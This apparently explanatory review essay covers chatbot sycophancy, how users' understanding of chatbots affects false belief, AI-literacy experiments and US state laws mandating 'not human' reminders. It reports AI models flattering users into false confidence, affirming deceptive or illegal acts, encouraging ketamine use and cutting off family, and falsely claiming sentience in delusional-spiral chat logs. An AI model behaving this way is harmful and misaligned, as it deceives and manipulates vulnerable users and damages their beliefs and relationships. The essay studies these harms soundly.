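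The researchers argue, correctly, that tiny increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. But they chose the model's settings arbitrarily, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people are at risk. It does show that, at least for an ideal reasoner, correcting the user's mental model of the bot removes nearly all the danger of extreme false confidence. This is probably the best theoretical case for teaching people about sycophancy, though the paper presents the result mainly as a warning that awareness is not enough.

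Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which a prosecutor sways a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. If 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the prosecutor can design a test that comes out positive for all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Then 60% of defendants test positive, and the judge convicts them all, although only half are guilty. But if the judge required 99% certainty, the prosecutor could obtain convictions for at most 30.3% of defendants, almost all of them guilty.

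So a correct model protects people much better against near-certainty than against milder false beliefs. In general,

chance of ever reaching confidence c in a falsehood ≤ starting odds × (1 − c)/c.

For someone who starts at even odds, the chance of becoming 90% confident in the falsehood is at most 1 in 9, and the chance of becoming 75% confident is at most 1 in 3. For someone who is already 90% sure of it (odds of 9), the chance of reaching 99% is at most 9 in 99, or about 9%. People who come to a chatbot with a strong false conviction therefore have less protection, even if they understand the chatbot perfectly.

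Konigsberg argues that informed users also fail to protect the people around them. In an extension of the model, each user talked for ten rounds with a friend after using the bot. When the bot had always flattered, friends of naive users ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than friends of people who had used an impartial bot, and friends of informed users ended up 9.8 points less confident. Konigsberg interprets this as a hidden bias that spreads because it sounds moderate. A simpler explanation is that informed users learn nothing from a bot that invents all its evidence, so they stay near 50% confidence and have nothing useful to tell their friends. The friends mostly miss out on learning the truth rather than adopting a false belief.

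### When the model is only roughly right

Ivan's success depends on details that no real user knows. Suppose the bot selects from ten headlines per round, but Ivan believes it selects from two. If he keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, the bot will find at least one alarming headline in 99.4% of rounds. With the right model, he would multiply his odds that vaccines are dangerous by about 1.006 per alarming report, because such a report is nearly certain whether or not they are. Instead he multiplies them by 21/16 and becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after 17 alarming reports. He discounts every report because he knows that the bot selects facts to flatter him, but he discounts them much too little. A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten facts about vaccines.

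The sycophancy rate can also change during a conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with varying degrees of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. A user who correctly judged the chatbot to be balanced at the start could be wrong later in the conversation. No people took part, so this is evidence about how chatbots adapt, not about how users respond. The paper also notes that users typically underestimate sycophancy.

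Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derived much the same mechanism and tested it on 557 people. Participants had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it. After the first and second rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel confirmed, although that sequence also fits the true rule. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot.

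| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot hindered people about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. The experiment supports the model's account of the harm, but it doesn't test the remedy, because nobody varied what participants believed about the chatbot.

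The version that praised people did no worse than the ordinary one. Here the damage seems to have come from the choice of examples. These contained no compliments and no false statements, so a user who had learned to distrust phrases like "great question" would be looking for a sign that wasn't there.

Nobody knows the exact value of π, the model's measure of sycophancy, for real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that puts it between 50% and 70%. Batista and Griffiths report that in the same study, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The difference matters because giving in to a user who happens to be right is sycophantic but does little harm.

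### Do people notice?

Informed users in the simulations estimate π by watching whether the reports follow their opinions. This works because they sometimes voice one view and sometimes the other. A user who always voices the same view learns much less. If that view is "dangerous", 64% of the reports from a factual flatterer are alarming when vaccines are safe, and 60% of the reports from an impartial bot are alarming when vaccines are dangerous, so the two situations look almost the same. To tell them apart, the user could claim to hold the opposite view. The flatterer's share of alarming reports would drop to 16%, while the impartial bot's would stay at 60%. Some researchers teach users to prompt in ways that counter sycophancy, but few people are likely to argue against their own view without being told to.

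In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to find and fix errors in two programs that train machine learning models. For one program, the students used a chatbot that validated their misconceptions, and for the other, a chatbot that corrected them. The chatbots were designed to behave alike when students had no misconceptions. With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs, relied more often on unhelpful advice and produced significantly worse programs. Yet 71% noticed no difference in sycophancy between the chatbots, and students rated both as equally helpful and reliable.

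These participants knew basic machine learning terms and had trained simple models, so they probably understood the technology better than most users. That knowledge didn't make the flattery obvious. The chatbot that corrected them was also polite, so they couldn't identify the flattering one by its tone. To recognise the flattery, they would have had to know which of their ideas were wrong, and they needed the chatbot's help with that. However, the study is small and did not compare these participants with people who knew less.

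People also ask chatbots to judge their behaviour, and they can't expose a bad judgement by running a program. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving somebody or breaking the law. The paper also compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI in three experiments with 2,405 people. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the conflict.

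The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined what participants wrote about the AI afterwards. They described it as objective, fair or unbiased in 7% of comments on the sycophantic version and 8% of comments on the other version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants therefore took flattery for an impartial verdict, but the comments can't show how many, because more than nine in ten didn't mention objectivity. An outside opinion seems worth having because it comes from someone with no stake in the quarrel, and a user who thinks a flattering chatbot is neutral is making the same mistake as Nora.

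### Do people mind?

Users who can recognize flattery may still prefer it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When users pushed back on factual questions in a benchmark test, the objective chatbot was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people who used the chatbots for everyday tasks rated the objective one less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

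These people evidently noticed something, but they experienced the lack of flattery as a fault. Bo and colleagues' participants did not penalise the chatbot that corrected them, perhaps because it was friendly and the corrections helped with a task they wanted to finish. The objective chatbot offered no such visible benefit, since users' finished writing was about equally good with every version.

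Users who recognise sycophancy also disagree about whether it is a problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9.5% of the discussions it analysed, such as that ChatGPT validates harmful thoughts or encourages people to cut off relationships. Other users valued the validation as emotional support, and some compared it to accepted psychotherapy techniques. Chandra and colleagues quote a user from an earlier study who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

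The simulated users only want to find out what is true, so they apply everything they know about the bot. A person who wants comfort can hold the same correct belief but not want to apply it, in which case the obstacle is their motivation rather than their mental model.

### People who suspected flattery and carried on

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. PPC Land reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found agreement in 86% of the exchanges in Brooks's chat logs and flattery in 91%. Chandra and colleagues point out that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but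 their delusions kept getting worse.

Part of the reason may be that the suspicion came late, whereas Ivan allows for flattery from the first message. Suppose Nora is 99.2% sure that vaccines are dangerous when she learns how her factual bot works. If she interprets every new report correctly but doesn't reconsider the old ones, she would need more than 40 further rounds on average to get back to 50%. If the bot always flatters and can invent its evidence, she learns nothing from new reports and stays at 99.2% permanently. To recover, she would have to discount everything that convinced her. That would be hard after weeks of conversation, because most people remember a conclusion far better than the individual messages that led to it.

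Two well-known cases can't show how often suspicion fails, because newspapers didn't report on people who became suspicious early and closed the app.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with human ones. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in over 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and over 80% in another. These signs include summaries of what the user had just said, which are also common in harmless conversations. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

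All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. The chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to do so within the next three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to continue for over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed sentience than after other messages. The chatbots therefore helped create the users' mental models as well as exploiting them. A user who starts with a correct belief may not keep it if the chatbot repeatedly contradicts it.

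We can't conclude from the logs that believing a chatbot is sentient makes people more likely to spiral into delusion. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. In about half of the cases, AI sentience was itself a theme of the delusion, so the belief may have been a symptom. Most of the identified conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model known for sycophancy, although the researchers also found sycophancy in GPT-5.

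One participant told the chatbot "you're just an AI", but then excused its lies, saying it might not have known it was lying, and promised not to abandon it after one fight. The participant knew the chatbot was an AI and had noticed that it might have deceived them, but still treated it as a friend they owed loyalty to.

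## Experiments that teach users how language models work

Ivan, the simulated user who knew how his flattering chatbot worked, came to almost no harm, but he had that knowledge from the start. Real people would have to learn it from a video, a text or a class, and they may forget it, learn something that doesn't help them, or become suspicious of everything a chatbot writes.

The first experiments with such lessons had encouraging results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, describe two of them. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that over-reliance fell after participants read a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is ideal because it means people got better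 at telling good advice from bad. But Puppart and Aru point out that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they know.

### Three videos

The most direct remedy for a wrong idea of how chatbots work is a mechanistic explanation of how the model produces text. Chen and colleagues tested one in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Their "machine" video explains next-word prediction by showing how an LLM might finish the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the…". A second video presents LLMs as tools, with a list of uses and some tips, and a third presents them as companions with intentions. All three last less than five minutes and have the same introduction and narrator.

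In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch one of the videos or none. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.0, versus 4.5 in the other groups) and for emotional ones (2.1 versus 1.6). The machine video did not lower either kind of rating.

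The video could hardly have lowered ratings of emotional capacities. People who watched no video already rated these close to the bottom of the scale, so most probably didn't believe that LLMs have feelings. Ratings of cognitive capacities had room to fall, but viewers apparently learned that an LLM predicts the next word without concluding that it is "just autocomplete" and can't reason.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half contradicted themselves, but these were as likely to be right as the others. In one self-contradictory answer, participants read that they could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that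 the government had completely banned diving there.

The videos didn't significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall, and every group agreed with it between 74% and 77% of the time. But the machine video made viewers less likely to agree with self-contradictory answers (57%, compared with 62% across all groups). They agreed with 87% of consistent answers, compared with 85% across all groups, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious in general.

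This is the best sign in the experiment that a mechanistic explanation helps, but participants who doubted a self-contradictory answer still had to guess which half of it was true. Across all groups, participants chose the right option for about 45% of the questions, whether or not Theta had contradicted itself. They also agreed with more of the wrong answers (80%) than the right ones (71%), a d' of about −0.3, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The questions were difficult, and the researchers suspect that people already held mistaken beliefs about them. The researchers didn't test whether the machine video changed how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, so the video may have only helped people notice contradictions.

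The script of the machine video never mentions that LLMs make mistakes. Viewers who read Theta's answers more critically must have either inferred this themselves or read more closely after hearing how LLMs generate text one word at a time. Close reading alone would not reveal a falsehood that is consistent.

An appendix to the paper reports that people who attributed more cognitive capacity to LLMs relied more on Theta, with the odds of agreeing with it about 1.18 times as high for each additional point. Attributing emotional capacity to LLMs was not significantly linked to agreement. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar difference between attributed intelligence and attributed feelings in people's use of ChatGPT's advice.

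The appendix also helps explain why the companion video changed beliefs without changing reliance. In the first experiment, the video had raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. Even if the correlation between these ratings and agreement were entirely causal, a half-point increase would raise agreement only from 76% to about 77%, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect.

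Using the chatbot may have taught people something that the machine video did not. Among viewers of the companion video, those who worked through Theta's answers before giving their ratings scored LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who gave their ratings first. Among viewers of the tool video, the corresponding ratings were 4.8 and 5.3. But the difference was not significant across all four groups together.

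### A text for school leavers

Puppart and Aru asked 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to solve eight maths puzzles using suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the suggestions were wrong. Beforehand, a control group of 17 students read a short introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction followed by an explanation of next-word prediction, advice on writing prompts, a list of limitations with screenshots of real errors, and tips such as checking facts elsewhere. These 19 students read for an average of 4.3 minutes, and the control group for 0.9 minutes.

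For each puzzle, students saw a solution by ChatGPT and decided whether to use it. If they declined, they chose from four other answers. In one of the faulty solutions, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its conclusion.

Students who had read the full text did not accept significantly fewer wrong suggestions than the control group (49% against 56%). The reported p-value of .236 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .47. However, these students rejected significantly more of the right suggestions than the control group (37% against 19%).

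These averages are enough to estimate both signal detection measures. The control group accepted 80.9% of the right suggestions (H) and 55.9% of the wrong ones (F). For the group that read the full text, the rates were 63.2% and 48.7%. Therefore

control: d' = z(80.9%) − z(55.9%) ≈ 0.87 − 0.15 ≈ 0.73 and c ≈ −0.51

full text: d' = z(63.2%) − z(48.7%) ≈ 0.34 − (−0.03) ≈ 0.37 and c ≈ −0.15.

With 36 students and four puzzles of each kind, the experiment could only roughly estimate the text's effects. It estimated that the text made students less willing to accept suggestions and halved their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones (d'). Judging by the spread of the results, the text could have lowered over-reliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by 13, and could have raised under-reliance by anywhere from 2 points to 33. The fall in d' may well be due to chance, but the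 evidence that students became more suspicious is somewhat stronger.

The experiment may also have favoured the text slightly. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on it, so the students who remained in that group were probably more conscientious than average.

Suspicion did not help students in this test. When they rejected a wrong suggestion from ChatGPT, they found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases, hardly better than the one in four expected from guessing. When they rejected a right suggestion, they couldn't be correct, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list. Assuming both groups did equally well after rejecting a wrong suggestion, students who had read the full text solved about 40% of the puzzles and the control group about 48%.

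The text's content may explain this result. It warned that ChatGPT can fail at simple problems that require mathematical and logical reasoning, and that its errors come unexpectedly. This is accurate, but it applies equally to all eight puzzles. The warning in Chiang and Yin's experiment was more specific. It told people that the AI was worse on unfamiliar data, which gave them some idea of when to doubt it.

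The text didn't make students think for longer either, as both groups took about one and a half minutes to decide. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong suggestions (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as support for the view that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But these students also rejected more of the right suggestions (0.35), so taking longer seems to reflect general suspicion more than skill at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

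### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school and got better results. The workshop explained how LLMs generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Working in small groups, pupils then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

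Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils about this.

| What pupils did | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
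| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The differences in accepting poor prompts, in follow-up questions and in final scores were significant, but the difference in accepting good prompts was not. This pattern suggests that the workshop made pupils more selective, although a direct test did not find that it reduced acceptance of poor prompts significantly more than acceptance of good ones (p = .23).

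Pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers give better evidence of selectivity. Both groups were more accurate after good prompts than after poor ones, and the judgments of pupils who had attended the workshop depended more on the quality of the prompt. But the researchers kept no transcripts, to protect pupils' privacy, so they didn't know what each pupil had read. They had only checked that poor prompts generally produce poor answers.

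The workshop also made rejecting a suggestion less harmful to pupils' scores. Pupils in the control group scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while pupils from the workshop scored 1.6 points higher. The French pupils had practised writing replacement prompts, whereas the Estonian students had learned to be suspicious but often could only guess at an alternative.

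The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start, for instance in science ability. Pupils in the workshop group also had to attend on two days, and the results exclude 27 who missed the second session. The evidence that this workshop caused the improvement is therefore weaker than it would be with random assignment.

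### Practice, time or the outcome?

These results don't necessarily show that a workshop succeeds where a short text fails. In the next table, H stands for accepting a good suggestion and F for accepting a bad one. Both measures are calculated from the groups' average rates.

| Group | H | F | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian students, introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
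| Estonian students, full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| French pupils, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| French pupils, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

In both studies, the lesson made young people less willing to accept what they were offered. Discrimination fell after the text and rose after the workshop, but neither change is clearly different from zero. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d' for each pupil separately and obtained averages of 0.53 and 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15).

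They also report that response bias, another name for a person's general readiness to accept, did not differ between the groups. This seems to contradict the table, but they used a different measure of it, β, which by the usual formula is

β = e^(d' × c).

For the rates in the table, β is about 0.79 without the workshop and 0.81 with it. These values are almost equal because d' rose while c moved towards zero, so their product hardly changed. Pupils became less willing to accept suggestions, but β is a poor measure of this when discrimination also changes.

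The text may have failed because it was too short, adding less than four minutes of reading. But longer training does not prevent all errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

 

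In the trial, each doctor had 75 minutes for six fictitious cases and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six diagnoses. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who could see only unaltered suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions included the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Three of the cases had no planted errors, so if the errors elsewhere didn't lower scores on those three, the gap in the faulty cases must have been about twice as large. The wrong answers misled these doctors even though they had medical knowledge and far more training than the French pupils.

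But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people with AI training.

Practice could also explain the result, because the French pupils rehearsed the habits that the researchers later measured. They practised on different subjects, so they must have learned a general habit, but it was one of improving prompts and asking again. Nobody tested whether they had become better at spotting a false answer to a well-written prompt.

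The outcome seems to be the most important difference. A pupil who has the science problem on paper can see, without knowing any science, that a prompt leaves out part of it, but a student almost has to solve a puzzle to find the error in ChatGPT's solution. Follow-up questions can also supply information that was missing from a prompt. They help less when a chatbot is simply wrong, because it may defend its error, as it did when Liu and colleagues' participants challenged it about matches on the moon.

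Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some students the workshop and others an equally long lecture, then testing both groups on poor prompts and wrong solutions. If the workshop helped only with the prompts, practice would have taught students to ask better questions but not to judge the answers better.

### Lessons about particular risks

A lesson can also teach people which questions to avoid asking. For *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) developed an animation and a set of images with help from six members of the public. They tested these materials on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT in various situations, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

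| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The higher-risk questions included whether to see a doctor about a symptom and what a blood test result meant. The lower-risk ones included what a blood test measures. Trust in ChatGPT fell overall, but people became more cautious only about the questions that the lesson described as risky.

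This is the clearest case of a lesson making people selective, probably because it taught them a specific belief about ability. They could apply the distinction before reading an answer, so they didn't have to recognise an error in it.

The trial measured intentions, not behaviour, and Ayre and colleagues note that people often don't do what they intend. Someone frightened by a test result may still ask ChatGPT. Participants had also just learned which answers the researchers would approve of. The lesson was based on what ChatGPT could do in early 2024, and chatbots have improved since.

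In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach people how to get less sycophantic answers. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

All 60 participants watched a video that introduced AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 received five general tips on prompting. The other 32 learned more about how chatbots agree with users and received five strategies, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

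Such training was clearly needed, because people who began with a worse ranking received worse advice. On average, each additional wrong item in a person's first list was associated with about a quarter of an additional wrong item in the chatbot's list. Flattery may not explain all of this, because people and chatbots can make the same mistake independently, and the researchers mention that a model may repeat an item just because it is already in the conversation.

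After the sycophancy training, the chatbot was much less likely to put people's wrong items in the same positions (the odds were about a quarter as high, relative to the change in the other group). But it repeated just as many of the wrong items, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The abstract describes the advice as improved, but the paper reports no improvement in the advice's measured quality. The trained group had also started out higher on a related measure of how closely the chatbot followed people's ordering, so part of the later fall on that measure may have happened without the training.

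The strategies are also hard to apply in this kind of conversation. A person who wants help with a ranking eventually has to mention it, and then the wrong items are part of the text the model continues. Users could ask for an independent ranking first and compare it with their own. This would remove the influence of their list, but they would still have to decide which ranking was better.

The study compares detailed training on sycophancy with general prompting tips, both given after a basic introduction to the problem. It therefore can't show what the introduction achieved. Koyuturk and colleagues call their results preliminary.

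### Ten answers to the same question

Seeing several replies to the same question could teach people that a chatbot picks from many possible replies. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question. The researchers expected that the variation would make the model look less like a human expert and help people decide how much to trust it.

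Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust or of how human the model seemed. With 19 participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. The interviews are more informative because they show how differently people interpreted the same demonstration.

Some participants drew the intended conclusion. One, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle about three girls and their siblings, decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But another thought that varied answers to a question about the light bulb showed how much the model knew. A third found the variation lifelike, and a fourth said that a person asked ten times would also give different answers.

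Agreement between the answers also misled people. When all ten gave the same main answer about the density of Jupiter, one participant concluded that the model might be drawing on a reliable database. Another said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Repetition is some evidence of accuracy, because a model's answers tend to vary when it is guessing. But the ten answers are not independent sources, and a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it in all of them. The text for the Estonian students recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, which could also lead them to trust repeated answers too much.

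### How lessons can backfire

Blanket distrust means that people reject right answers along with wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting an answer rises but their discrimination doesn't improve. Only the Estonian experiment, which is small, shows this. A general aversion to ChatGPT is a reasonable explanation for its result. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance did fall by 7 percentage points, and their data are compatible with a much larger fall.

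A lesson creates false confidence when it leaves people thinking they understand or can handle a chatbot better than they do, so they take less care. Two experiments have found parts of this. People who watched any of Chen and colleagues' videos were more confident in their ratings of LLMs' mental capacities than people who watched nothing (5.0 against 4.5 out of 7). This included viewers of the companion video, whose ratings differed from everyone else's, so the extra confidence can't have come from learning the truth. Viewers of the machine video also felt better able to get LLMs to do what they want (5.2 against 4.7), although the video gives no advice on using them.

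The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did not use it any better. They were not more confident in their answers to the puzzles, though. A feeling of understanding would do harm by leading people to check a chatbot's answers less, but neither experiment measured whether it does. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, people who had watched the machine video did not agree with Theta more often.

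These feelings are a reason not to judge a lesson by what people say they learned. Among the French pupils, scores on the science problems had practically no correlation with answers to a questionnaire about generative AI (r = 0.01) or with answers about their own thinking habits (r = 0.04).

Greater liking means that an explanation makes people feel warmer towards chatbots, which could lead them to use and trust chatbots more. Viewers of the machine video rated their feelings towards LLMs at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for people who watched no video. A clear explanation may have made an unfamiliar technology less frightening. Viewers may also have been impressed by the technology, as the script mentions that a person would need thousands of years to read as much text as an LLM learns from.

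This complicates Tully and colleagues' suggestion that AI seems less magical once people learn how it works. However, the video's viewers did not trust LLMs' output significantly more than people who had watched nothing, and so far there is no evidence that their greater liking harms anyone.

### Persuasion and attachment

None of these experiments measured persuasion or emotional dependence, so they can't show whether explaining how language models work would protect people from either. Orchinik and Rand's short warning reduced political persuasion, but it mainly told people that somebody can instruct a chatbot to persuade them. Warnings about biased writing suggestions had no such effect. A useful trial would give some people Orchinik and Rand's warning and others the machine video before both groups talk to a persuasive chatbot. If only the warning worked, schools would have reason to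 spend less time on next-word prediction and more on who writes a chatbot's instructions.

Chen and colleagues leave the question of dependence to later research. Their results give some reason to doubt that the machine video would help most people, since participants already attributed little emotional capacity to LLMs and the video did not lower this further. The video might help more with the minority who think their chatbot loves them. But the second experiment excluded anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week, which probably ruled out almost everyone with a strong attachment to one.

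## Reminders that the chatbot is not human

People usually get a lesson about chatbots once, often before they are attached to one. A growing number of American states require companion apps to repeat a much shorter message, that the user is not talking to a human.

Reminders are meant to weaken users' attachment to chatbots, on the theory that people become dependent partly because they lose sight of what a chatbot is. Bores, a New York lawmaker, gives a careful version of this argument in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. Bores argues that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts this process. On this account, the reminder only brings back to mind something users already know.

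### What the laws require

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), covers users of every age. The operator must notify them at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice, spoken or written, must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". The rule took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

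The full law, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts customer service bots and tools designed mainly for research or productivity. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

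California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower. An early draft, summarised in the California Assembly's *SB 243*, would have required reminders for all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The final text, in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires the three-hour reminder, which also suggests a break, only for users the operator knows are minors. For everyone else, according to a California Senate analysis, the operator must give notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human.

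In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will remove even this reminder. From July 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must tell them periodically, in language suited to their age, that they are interacting with AI. The law sets no interval, but it also limits a child's session to one hour unless a parent changes the setting, so most children would never reach a three-hour reminder. The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of the new duties start in July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026), so California appears to have no periodic reminder for minors in the six months between.

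Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All of them require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often eleven of the states require reminders.

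| Who receives periodic reminders | How often | States |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Every three hours | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| All users | Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |
| Minors only | Every three hours | California (before Adam's Law), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |

Someone in New York who chats with a companion for half an hour every evening will see the opening notice each time but never the three-hour reminder. Someone who talks for seven hours without stopping will see the notice three times, at the start and after three and six hours. Emotional dependence tends to build up over many conversations, so reminders timed within a single conversation will miss a lot of it. New York's law also doesn't define whether a conversation counts as "continuing" if someone breaks off for dinner and then resumes.

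### An argument against reminders

In an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that reminders may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and an interview by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, set out their reasoning, which has four premises:

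1. People who are attached to a chatbot already know that it isn't human.
2. Some people confide in it precisely because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them.
3. Confiding in someone or something strengthens attachment.
4. A reminder can make an isolated person feel even more alone.

If users already know that a chatbot is not human, reminding them shouldn't make them less attached. The reminder could increase their attachment if it encourages them to confide in the chatbot.

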